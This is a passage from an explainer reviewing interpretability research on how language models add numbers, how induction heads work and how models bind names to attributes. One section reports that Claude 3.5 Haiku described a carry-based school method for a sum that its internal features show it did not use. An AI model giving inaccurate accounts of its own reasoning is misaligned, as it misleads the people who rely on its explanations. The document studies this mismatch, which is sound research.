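Nikankin and colleagues chose the rule types by looking at plots, and they acknowledge that this may impose human ideas on the model. The matching test is also fairly lenient. Half of all prompts have an even first operand, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would overlap with that rule by about 50%, not far below the 60% threshold. The program also tried many rules, including 83 different remainders for each operand and for the answer. The team set the threshold by judging the matches by eye, and they don't report how many unimportant neurons would also have received a label.

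Some labels are only approximate. The program labelled one subtraction neuron as detecting multiples of 8, but the ten numbers the neuron promotes most are all multiples of 16.

The removal experiments avoid some of these problems, because meaningless labels would not predict which prompts the removals affect. But they can't show that the neurons are independent. Suppose a model used the school procedure and worked out all the digits at once. It would need neurons that promote every number with 5 as its tens digit, and removing them would reduce accuracy on exactly the prompts whose answers have a 5 there. As with the board patterns in OthelloGPT, one short description could generate many rules that look separate.

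The larger gap is that many of the rules depend on the answer. To respond to answers between 150 and 180, a neuron first needs a rough value for 226 − 68, which it can easily get by subtracting one operand from the other in its weighted sum. Detecting that the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 is much harder, because the model has to combine the remainders of both operands, which is modular arithmetic again.

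Rules about answers make up a large part of the bag. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita applied the same matching method to 784 addition neurons in Llama 3 8B. They counted 808 labels for the answer's digits, 596 for its remainder and 387 for its range, and far fewer for single operands. The bag of heuristics therefore explains well how a model combines partial descriptions of an answer, but mostly not how the model obtains them. One proposal is that models add numbers by rotating them along a helix.

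### Signs of organisation

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested whether separate groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds digits. In one example, a model computes 347 + 231 = 578, and they replace the activations of its units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the groups are independent, the answer should become 573.

In Llama 3 8B, swaps like this produced exactly the predicted number 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. Similar swaps worked in Llama 3 70B, though less often, and in OLMo 2 7B. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristic neurons are parts of these groups. For example, a neuron that responds to a remainder after division by 5 may help produce the units digit, and one that responds to answers from 900 to 999 may help produce the hundreds digit. They informally checked some of the neurons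 most sensitive to each digit, and the neurons' rules usually fitted their group.

These groups are much less selective than the 200 neurons per layer that Nikankin and colleagues used, since together they include about 60% of the neurons in each layer. The groups also don't account for carrying. When the units digits produced a carry, as in 347 + 415, the model usually gave an answer that was 10 too low. The carry, which the school procedure needs to get many sums right, must come from somewhere else.

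Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more compact organisation in Llama 3.1 8B, where addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons instead left it at 86%.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector whose direction gives the sum's remainder after division by the period. For 18 + 4, the period-5 vector points to 2 and the period-2 vector points to 0, because 22 leaves those remainders. Some of these neurons would probably match a remainder rule individually, but removing neurons by label can't reveal the simple rule they follow together, which is to find the sum's remainder for each period.

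The model uses the same neurons to calculate with months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though its embeddings for the months form a circle that it could move around instead. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from month questions into ordinary additions, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases.

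This is good evidence against a completely unorganised bag of heuristics, at least for addition in one layer of one model. It doesn't replace the wider account, which covers four operators and about 16 layers. Feucht and colleagues also think they missed some neurons with longer periods, and they didn't study how the model turns 14 into February. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, also from 2026, calls a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models an open problem.

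### Models that read one digit at a time

All four models that Nikankin and colleagues studied read numbers up to at least 520 as single tokens, and the Llama models do so up to 1,000. The procedure taught in school works on separate digits, so the team acknowledges that models with single-digit tokens might work differently. Later studies have often kept to models that read multi-digit numbers as single tokens. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), for instance, left Qwen2.5-7B out of its arithmetic experiments because that model splits most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens.

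Baeumel and colleagues studied Gemma 2 9B, which writes its answer one digit at a time, so for 347 + 231 it first produces only the 5. At that step, they found many neurons sensitive to the hundreds, some in a few layers sensitive to the tens, possibly to check for a carry, and none sensitive to the units. A model like this has an easier task at each step, and the bag of heuristics may not describe it well.

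### Symbols, words and code

If the rules are about numbers themselves, a model should use the same neurons however someone phrases the problem. Stolfo and colleagues had found some evidence of this in GPT-J. In one late layer, half of the 400 most important neurons were the same for numerals and number words, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

Naganna and colleagues tested the idea on the labelled neurons, using three Llama 3 models and the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. In the late layers, these shared neurons were enough to preserve most of the models' performance on addition and subtraction, and removing them greatly reduced it. Multiplication and division needed larger sets of neurons.

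Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures occur because the same circuit is in the wrong state, not because the model uses a different circuit.

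The transfer shows that the neurons have compatible effects in every format, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion drawn from it. The copied activations come from late layers of a run that solved the same problem, so they may already contain the answer. The transfer would then correct the failed run even if that run had gone wrong much earlier or used other neurons.

The evidence that the neurons follow the same rules in each format is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, about 81% of the shared neurons received a label, and the sets of rule types assigned to a neuron overlapped substantially between formats. But on average only 30.6% of the labelled neurons had exactly the same rule types in all three formats. The share ranged from 53.9% for addition to 20.1% for multiplication. Either many neurons change roles between formats, or the labels are too imprecise to show that their roles stay the same.

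de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, found much less sharing when the numbers themselves were written out, as in "forty-four plus twenty-two". They studied 13 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters, and compared the most important 1% of neurons for each format. English words and numerals had about a quarter of these neurons in common. For Spanish and Italian the share was closer to an eighth. Typical accuracy fell from 87.4% with numerals to 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

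The two studies selected neurons differently, which probably explains part of the gap. Naganna and colleagues used only problems that the model solved, while de Varda and colleagues included its wrong answers. In the second study, models almost always got a written-out problem wrong when they made little use of their numeral neurons, and were right more often, but still often failed, when they used them heavily. Both results would make sense if models have one main set of arithmetic neurons and often fail to activate it properly for unfamiliar formats. De Varda and colleagues point out that this kind of overlap doesn't show which algorithm the shared neurons implement, so it could be a bag of heuristics or something more organised.

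## Fitting formulas to activations: whether language models add by rotation

A bag of heuristics can favour 95 as the answer to 36 + 59 only if earlier parts of the model have already established that the answer is near 95 and ends in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a tidier account, concluding that language models store numbers on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring, and add them by rotation, using the clock algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Nikankin and colleagues had reported a bag of heuristics in the first two a few months earlier, so the disagreement isn't simply due to studying different models.

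### Numbers on a helix

The task was to add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the 10,000 possible questions correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, which has the simplest neurons.

Kantamneni and Tegmark applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's activations for single numbers and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The period is the number of steps it takes to go once round a circle. The direction along which the activations varied most also rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. They combined the two patterns in one formula:

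activation for a = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The nine terms in brackets depend only on a. The researchers fitted the matrix C at each layer, and it gives each term its own direction in activation space. They call the result a generalised helix because it combines a linear term with four circles, where an ordinary helix has only one.

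Choosing the periods took some judgement. Kantamneni and Tegmark included a period of 100 partly because we write numbers in base 10, and the period-2 wave disappeared from the Fourier transform when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360. Later tests gave them better reasons to keep it.

With numbers in this form, a model could add 36 and 59 by adding the linear terms and the angles:

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Sum |
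|---|---|---|---|
| Linear term | 36 | 59 | 95 |
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180°, an odd number |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0°, a multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180°, a last digit of 5 |
| Period 100 | 130° | 212° | 342°, the position of 95 |

All four periods divide 100, so the circles can't distinguish 95 from 195, and the model needs the linear term for that.

Adding numbers using only the linear terms would require great precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99. The fit was close (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% of them right. On a circle with period 2 or 10, neighbouring numbers are far apart, so small errors matter less.

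### Patching in a fitted number

Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether GPT-J uses the helix, since a good fit alone doesn't show that it does. When the model reads 12 + 59, replacing its activation at the token 12 with the one it had for 36 should raise the logit of 95, the new sum. They instead inserted the activation that their formula gives for 36. If the logit rises almost as much, the formula captures most of what the model uses.

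They compared the helix with the first nine principal components of the activations and with a ninth-degree polynomial in a. This table gives the average rise in the correct answer's logit, at the best layer for each method:

| Patched in | a + b | a − 23 | a ÷ 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 | Solve x − a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 8.34 | 7.45 | 5.48 | 7.86 | 6.70 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 5.16 | 4.56 |
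| Principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 5.24 | 6.65 | 4.77 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.55 | 4.84 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the true activation's effect with only nine terms. Principal components, which capture whatever varies most whether or not the model uses it, recover 74%. Shuffling the numbers before fitting produced a helix with no useful effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit just any data. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the other 20%. Removing the helix's directions from the activations damaged addition about as much as removing the activations entirely.

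In the tasks in the last three columns, the helix does worse than principal components, and in the division task it does no better than the polynomial. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the activations probably contain further structure that other tasks use. Their evidence therefore supports the helix as the part of a number's representation that matters for addition and simple subtraction, but not as a complete description of how models store numbers.

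### The step from two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark identified three stages that follow after GPT-J has stored the operands a and b. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the logits of likely answers. In patching tests at some layers, a nine-term helix for a + b matched the last token's activations better than 27 principal components did.

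About 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough to answer 80% of the prompts when the rest were fixed at their averages. The researchers fitted each of these neurons' pre-activations with a formula containing linear and periodic terms in a, b and a + b. The model performed about 75% as well with the fitted values as with the real pre-activations.

This shows which properties of a question the neurons respond to, but not how they add, because the formula already contains a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they don't know how the neurons turn the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. They suspect the neurons use the trigonometric identities behind the clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate that computation. Nanda and colleagues' earlier account of a much smaller network had the same gap.

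The gap weakens the conclusion that all three models use the clock algorithm. The pizza algorithm also produces a circle for a + b, by averaging two points and doubling the angle. A helix for the sum is therefore evidence of the result's format but not of how the model computed it. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention the pizza algorithm and allow that the clock "could be one method of an ensemble". In Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, the helix for the sum explained less of the last token's effect.

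GPT-J's mistakes fit the circles better than they fit a failure to carry. When it gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. If we score candidates for 36 + 59 with the clock formula and give the four circles equal weight, 95 gets 4, 85 and 105 get 3.81, and 94 and 96 get only 1.12. An error of 10 scores well because it only slightly changes the position on the largest circle and leaves the other positions the same. Kantamneni and Tegmark also checked whether the model was forgetting to carry. If it were, answers that were 10 too low should have been more common when the units digits added up to 10 or more, but they weren't.

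### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The next month, Anthropic published an account of how one of its own commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does the same kind of sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a replacement for the model's neurons out of 30 million features, which are often easier to interpret than neurons. Only a few features are active at a time. For a given prompt, the team can graph how the active features influence one another and the answer, then test parts of the graph by changing those features in the original model.

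For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main paths:

- **Rough size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough path can be off by up to 4 and still select the right answer.

The features in between are what the team calls lookup-table features. One is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, much as a child might remember that 6 + 9 ends in 5.

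When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of that procedure. The description is right about adding the last digits, but the two paths don't need a separate carry, because the rough path estimates the whole sum, including anything a person would carry. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learned this separately from how to add.

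The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that doesn't ask an arithmetic question. In a list of academic citations, it was active just before the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998, as expected if the model looks up last digits in a table.

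This is good evidence that the features affect the answer, but weaker evidence that nothing else does, because the replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly and the method takes the original's attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are successes. If the model also had a carrying mechanism, the graph might have missed it.

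### One sum, three accounts

The table below shows how each account explains 36 + 59. The examples in the first column illustrate the types of rule that Nikankin and colleagues found. They do not come from neurons traced for this sum.

| | Bag of heuristics | Rotation | Parallel paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Neurons for ranges raise the logits of all numbers from, say, 90 to 100 | The linear terms add up to 95 and the period-100 angles to 342° | Near 36 plus near 60 is near 92 |
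| Last digit | Neurons for remainders raise the logits of odd numbers and numbers ending in 5 | The angles on the smaller circles add up to the positions of 95 | Ending in 6 plus ending in 9 is ending in 5 |
| Choice | 95 satisfies the most rules | 95 is at the right position on every circle | 95 satisfies both paths |
| Main gap | How the model finds the answer's properties | How neurons combine the angles | How closely the features match the model's own parts |

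The accounts all agree that the model combines approximate information about size with exact information about remainders, and that it doesn't work through the digits from right to left as a child would.

Rules and circles also conflict much less than they seem to. On the period-10 circle, the cosine of the angle between the sum and the position of 5 is 1 if the sum ends in 5 and 0.81 if it ends in 4 or 6. A neuron that computes this cosine as a weighted sum of its inputs, and fires only when the cosine is above 0.9, will detect sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would label it with a remainder rule, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads the helix. Both descriptions would be correct. The bag of heuristics may largely describe what GPT-J does in layers 19 to 27, once the helix for the sum exists.

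*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) follows the common division of the field into evidence for algorithms and evidence for heuristics. It lists the helix as evidence that models use algorithms, then offers its own layer-by-layer account of Llama 3 8B. But if many heuristic neurons read circular representations of numbers, the same neurons can count as evidence for either side.

The disagreement is about how the model gets from the operands to the sum. Rotation applies one formula to every pair of digits, whereas a lookup table needs a separate entry for each pair. If the two operands arrive separately, a plain neuron can't fire only for pairs with a given sum, because its pre-activation is a function of one operand plus a function of the other. Suppose it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both pre-activations are positive. Its pre-activations for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same positive total,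 so it must also fire for at least one of them, and neither of those sums is 5. A model built from such neurons needs an intermediate step, which could be a set of table entries or a group of neurons that together approximate a rotation.

The methods may have exaggerated the difference. Lindsey and colleagues describe the model with features that are mostly inactive, which would tend to break a smooth rotation into many narrow pieces. A Fourier transform instead turns narrow pieces into smooth waves. For example, a neuron that fires only for sums ending in 5 repeats its pattern every ten numbers, and the transform rewrites that pattern as waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Three of those periods are also in the helix, so finding them doesn't by itself rule out a table of digits.

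### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could test the missing step with an activation that matches no whole number. They would take the activation for 36 and rotate only its period-10 circle by 18°, halfway from 6 to 7. They would then have the model add 59 and measure the sum's position on the period-10 circle.

If the model rotates, that circle should also turn by about 18°, and half the turn should have half the effect. If the model looks up pairs of digits, the sum's last digit should stay near 5 and then switch to 6 as the entry for 7 + 9 replaces the one for 6 + 9. The bag of heuristics gives no clear prediction, because most of its rules start from properties of the answer. None of the three studies reports this experiment.

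A smooth turn would not prove that the model uses the clock algorithm. Averaging, as in the pizza algorithm, would also produce one, and so would a table whose entries overlapped enough to blend together. Researchers could distinguish the clock from the pizza by having the model add numbers whose last digits are opposite each other on the period-10 circle, such as 36 and 51. A pizza's period-10 signal for the sum should almost vanish, while a clock's should be as strong as it is for other sums.

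Removing parts of a model would help to distinguish the table from the bag of heuristics. Both 36 + 59 and 37 + 58 equal 95, but they use different entries in a table of last digits. Removing the entry for 6 + 9 should damage only the first sum, while removing neurons that detect sums ending in 5 should damage both. The *Polymer* result suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku has parts specific to a pair of digits, but a model could easily have both kinds of part, one feeding the other.

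### Neurons that fit two descriptions

Feucht and colleagues have taken the closest look so far at the missing step. They found the 28 neurons in layer 18 on which Llama 3.1 8B's addition heavily depends. Each is a gated neuron, which computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. Kantamneni and Tegmark had suspected that gating led Llama to use other methods besides the clock, but the clock algorithm itself needs multiplication, which plain neurons lack.

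In questions about hours, days and months, about 17 of the 28 neurons use a separate weighted sum for each number. For example, one half of neuron 8887 responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other half responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, so the neuron responds strongly to six hours after 15:00. Together, the period-5 neurons indicate the sum's remainder, as the rotation account requires, although neuron 8887 on its own looks like an entry in a lookup table for remainders.

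So at least in this layer, table entries and rotation can describe the same neurons at different levels. These descriptions fit ordinary additions less neatly, because both halves of every neuron respond to both numbers. Feucht and colleagues also describe what the neurons do, but don't derive from the weights why their outputs always add up to the right direction. Yip and colleagues had derived such an explanation for part of a pizza network.

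The researchers did test some of the circles. Two of the 28 neurons handle odd and even sums, and removing those two shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers. The researchers also trained probes to read the circles during ordinary additions, then used the probes to change the sum the circles represented in questions about months, days and hours. The answers usually changed as intended, but only when the circles were made ten times larger than normal. The need for such a large increase suggests that the model also has other information about the sum.

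*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls this circuit a "truly general and reliable algorithm", while warning that a single name can hide several interacting mechanisms. The circuit is general, since the model uses it for four kinds of question. But "reliable" is somewhat too strong, because the model answers only 82% of the month questions correctly, even when the number of months to add is 12 or less.

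### Sums with several steps

Many calculations use a sum only as an intermediate step. In one example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a line of code that asserts the value of (4 + 5) × 3. The features for 4 + 5 push the model to output 9. Other features detect that a multiplication follows and direct the 9 into it, so the model answers 27. The addition features seem to be the same whether or not the sum is the final answer.

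Llama 3.1 8B also answers month questions in two steps, adding first and then converting the sum into a month, and errors can come from the second step. Feucht and colleagues took activations from month questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, and copied them into ordinary additions. The model then produced the correct sum in 63% of the tests, so in those cases it had added correctly but failed at the conversion. Goodfire's plain-language companion to the study, *a geometric calculator*, suggests that a model would use addition for month questions because it has a limited number of weights, so training favours reusing an adder that already works.

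### Models that write one digit at a time

The helix study used only numbers that each model reads as a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark expected models that read each digit as a separate token to need extra steps. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

Because the model writes the largest digit first, it has to anticipate carries from columns it hasn't written yet. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens column to 14 and the units column to 11. Measured in hundreds, the tens and units columns are worth 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is the whole-number part, 1, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6, and the full answer is 651.

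Wen and colleagues propose that the model tracks the 1.51 as a continuous quantity, with some noise, and then rounds it down. Mistakes should therefore be common when the quantity is close to a whole number and rare in between. The errors followed this pattern, and the best fit gave noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, the model would almost never get the carry wrong at 1.51 but would get it wrong 16% of the time at 0.95.

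The noise may not be random, though. If the model looked exactly one column ahead and assumed average digits in the columns beyond, its estimate when adding three random numbers would have an error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the fitted value. Baeumel and colleagues found neurons in Gemma 2 9B that are consistent with looking only one digit ahead. If Qwen3-4B does the same, its mistakes should be predictable from the digits it ignores.

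The team's direct test of the carry signal is also less convincing than it looks. They pushed the model's final-layer activations from a typical state for the digit 4 towards a typical state for the digit 5, and the output changed from 4 to 5. Activations near a carry threshold needed a smaller push. But because the final layer feeds directly into the logits, a push towards 5 would raise the logit of 5 whether or not the direction represented a carry.

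The correction experiment is more informative. It used probes to read the column's own total and the carry quantity from the activations, then replaced digits that were inconsistent with both. This raised per-digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a related test, supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column total raised it only to 90.5%. The model adds a single column well, and most of its mistakes come from the carry.

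Claude 3.5 Haiku divides the work in a similar way. For the first digit of 36 + 59, a model like Qwen3-4B would need an exact column total, 3 + 5 = 8, and a rough value for the contribution from the column to the right, 1.5. Its errors also resemble GPT-J's. A tens digit that is off by one makes the answer wrong by 10, which is GPT-J's most common error. But GPT-J's errors weren't linked to carrying, so the two models may make the same mistake in different ways.

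Wen and colleagues present their result as a refinement of the helix. They also report that the final-layer states for 0 and 9 are far apart, although they would be neighbours on a period-10 circle. That layer mostly reflects the digit the model is about to write, so the model could still be using circles to add in earlier layers. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites research that found similar wave-like number codes in several families of models, and found that a model's accuracy could be predicted from how closely its output representations followed them. The circles are therefore much better established, across more models, than any account of how a model adds with them.

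## Swapping activations between inputs: induction heads and matching names to attributes

Language models often have to reuse something from earlier in a text, for example to continue a phrase that has already appeared or to recall which attribute goes with which name in a list. Researchers had a simple explanation for each ability. They then copied activations from one input into another, which showed how much each explanation left out.

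Any explanation of a network implies that some activations are interchangeable, and researchers can test the explanation by swapping them. For example, if an attention head's output depends only on the current word, replacing it with the head's output from any other text with the same current word should not change the model's predictions. An explanation can also imply that a swap will change the answer in a particular way. Csordás and colleagues tested this kind of prediction by swapping learned subspaces in recurrent networks.

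### The two-head story

If a text mentions Mr. Dursley and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", the obvious continuation is "ley". An induction head is an attention head that makes this kind of prediction. When a token A appears a second time, the head attends to the token B that followed it the first time, and raises B's logit.

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query, and passes on a third vector, the value, from those positions.

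The model reads "Dursley" as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "urs", the induction head needs to find the earlier "ley", but nothing in the embedding of "ley" shows that it came after "urs". The explanation that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) gave in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* therefore involves two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about the first "urs" to the position of the "ley" that follows it.
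2. At the second "urs", the induction head's query matches the key at "ley", because that key contains the copied information.
3. The induction head passes on the embedding of "ley", which raises the logit of "ley".

### Testing the story by scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a general way to test such explanations. Researchers specify which parts of the input matter to each activation, then run the network with everything else taken from a different, randomly chosen input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

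In *Causal Scrubbing: Results on Induction Heads* (2022), a Redwood team applied the method to a small transformer with two layers, eight attention heads per layer, and no neurons. Two heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads. The team measured the model's loss only after tokens for which repetition usually helps predict the next token.

The model's normal loss on these tokens was 0.160. When the team replaced the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. Each explanation's score is the share of this 0.053 increase that it avoids:

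score = (0.213 − loss) / 0.053

The simple explanation scored 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The team also tested the explanation's three parts separately. Taking the values only from token embeddings scored 90%, taking the keys only from the previous-token head scored 79%, and taking the queries only from the current token's embedding scored 51%.

The team then let the induction heads use more information from the real text. These are the scores, in percent, for scrubbing each part alone and all three together:

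| What the induction heads can use | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| 1. Typical effects of all first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| 2. Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| 3. Also the full outputs of four first-layer heads | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| 4. As in 2, with a simple rule for three of those heads | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
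| 5. As in 4, with exceptions for the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

The first change helped because many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which alters its representation in a predictable way. The team suspected that the induction heads had learned to use this altered representation, so they included the first-layer heads' effects on the real tokens but took the attention weights from the other text.

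The second change allows for longer matches. A repeated phrase is more likely when both "D" and "urs" match an earlier passage than when only "urs" does.

The third change involves heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, one head attended to every earlier occurrence of the word. Copies of a token have identical embeddings, so the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current one. But with attention weights from another text, the head attends to the wrong tokens and loses the signal. The score rose to 91% when the team stopped scrubbing three such heads and the previous-token head.

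That version is less specific, because it lets those four heads use anything in the text. In the fourth version, the team treated the three copy-matching heads as if they attended only to the current token, and the score was still 86%. The fifth version adds a short list of places where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after "a", "an" or a curly quotation mark.

In every row of the table, the combined score is within two points of the product of the three separate scores. For the simple story, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. The errors in the three parts therefore seem to compound, so an explanation can be fairly accurate about each part and still fail to account for most of the behaviour.

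The remaining 11% includes further exceptions in the previous-token head, and the list treats all its exceptions alike though the head behaves differently in each. More importantly, these tests show which information the induction heads use, but not how they use it. None of the versions specifies how a query built from three tokens finds a matching key.

The simple two-head explanation scored low. The team asked some of the researchers behind the induction-head paper to predict the score, and their guesses were roughly right. They had apparently never thought the explanation was complete, though a reader of the neat diagram could easily have thought so.

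### How much in-context learning the heads explain

Olsson and colleagues also argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Later studies suggest that the size of this role depends on how in-context learning is defined.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared two measures. The first, few-shot accuracy, is how often the model answers a new example of a task correctly after seeing ten worked examples. The second, which Olsson and colleagues had used, is how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

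Researchers have also compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. Adding those outputs to a model's activations can make it perform the task on a prompt without useful examples. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did.

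Some heads partly do both jobs, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while leaving the top 2% of function vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads. On the other measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models. The earlier researchers reached a different conclusion partly because they had mostly studied small models and had not separated the two kinds of head.

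Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same division of labour in three models of about 3 billion parameters. The division was less sharp in two of them, one that the team had enlarged during training by duplicating layers and one that applies the same block of layers twice. Both relied more on induction heads than the third model, which was conventional.

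Induction heads can be essential when the task consists of repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did only somewhat better.

Induction heads might also matter during training, even if a finished model hardly needs them for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt observed that many function vector heads start out as induction heads, and speculated that learning to copy helps a model learn the more abstract skill. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter model with a loss that left out tokens it could have copied, which were 31.7% of the training tokens. This cut the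 model's accuracy at repeating random sequences by 66%. Only one of its 128 heads became a strong induction head, compared with 12 in a normally trained model.

The team then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". The new model averaged 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. In some tasks, the right answer appeared among the examples, so a model could copy it. Without those cases, the new model did better, averaging 22.1% to the normal model's 15.1%.

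So a model can learn these tasks without the usual burst of strong induction heads. The new model kept some ability to copy, though, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn them without any copying. Both models also scored low, so harder kinds of in-context learning might develop differently.

### Matching by place in the list

To answer "Ann loves pie, Tim loves jam. What does Tim love?", a model has to keep track of which food goes with which person, a task researchers call binding.

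In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that models attach an abstract tag to each name and the same tag to its attribute, then answer a question about a person by finding the attribute with that person's tag. They estimated the tags as vectors by averaging activations over many prompts, then swapped them in LLaMA 30B on lists of two people and two countries.

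If the proposal is right, exchanging either the countries' tags or the names' tags should make the model mix up the two people, and exchanging both should restore the correct answers. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3% after either single exchange, and returned to at least 97% after both. Adding random vectors instead had almost no effect.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tag reflects a pair's place in the order of the list, not simply a token's location in the text. Altering the model's position information so that the two names appeared to trade places had made little difference. One of their seven-pair lists began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In Llama 2 7B, one direction in activation space tracked the order of the pairs. Pushing the activation for Box Z one step along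 it made the model answer that Box Z contained the stone, and two steps gave the map. Three steps should have given the coat, the fourth item, but the model answered "map" again.

By 2025, the prevailing view was that models find the right pair by its position in the list. Most of the evidence came from lists of two or three pairs, and this explanation predicted models' behaviour less well on longer lists.

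### Three routes to an answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 clauses and found that models combine position with two other routes. Consider this prompt: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The three routes all lead to "tea":

- With the positional route, the model keeps the number of Tim's clause, the fourth, and retrieves the item from that clause.
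- With the lexical route, it keeps the name Tim and retrieves the item from the clause that contains it.
- With the reflexive route, it keeps a pointer to the word "tea" itself and retrieves that word from the list.

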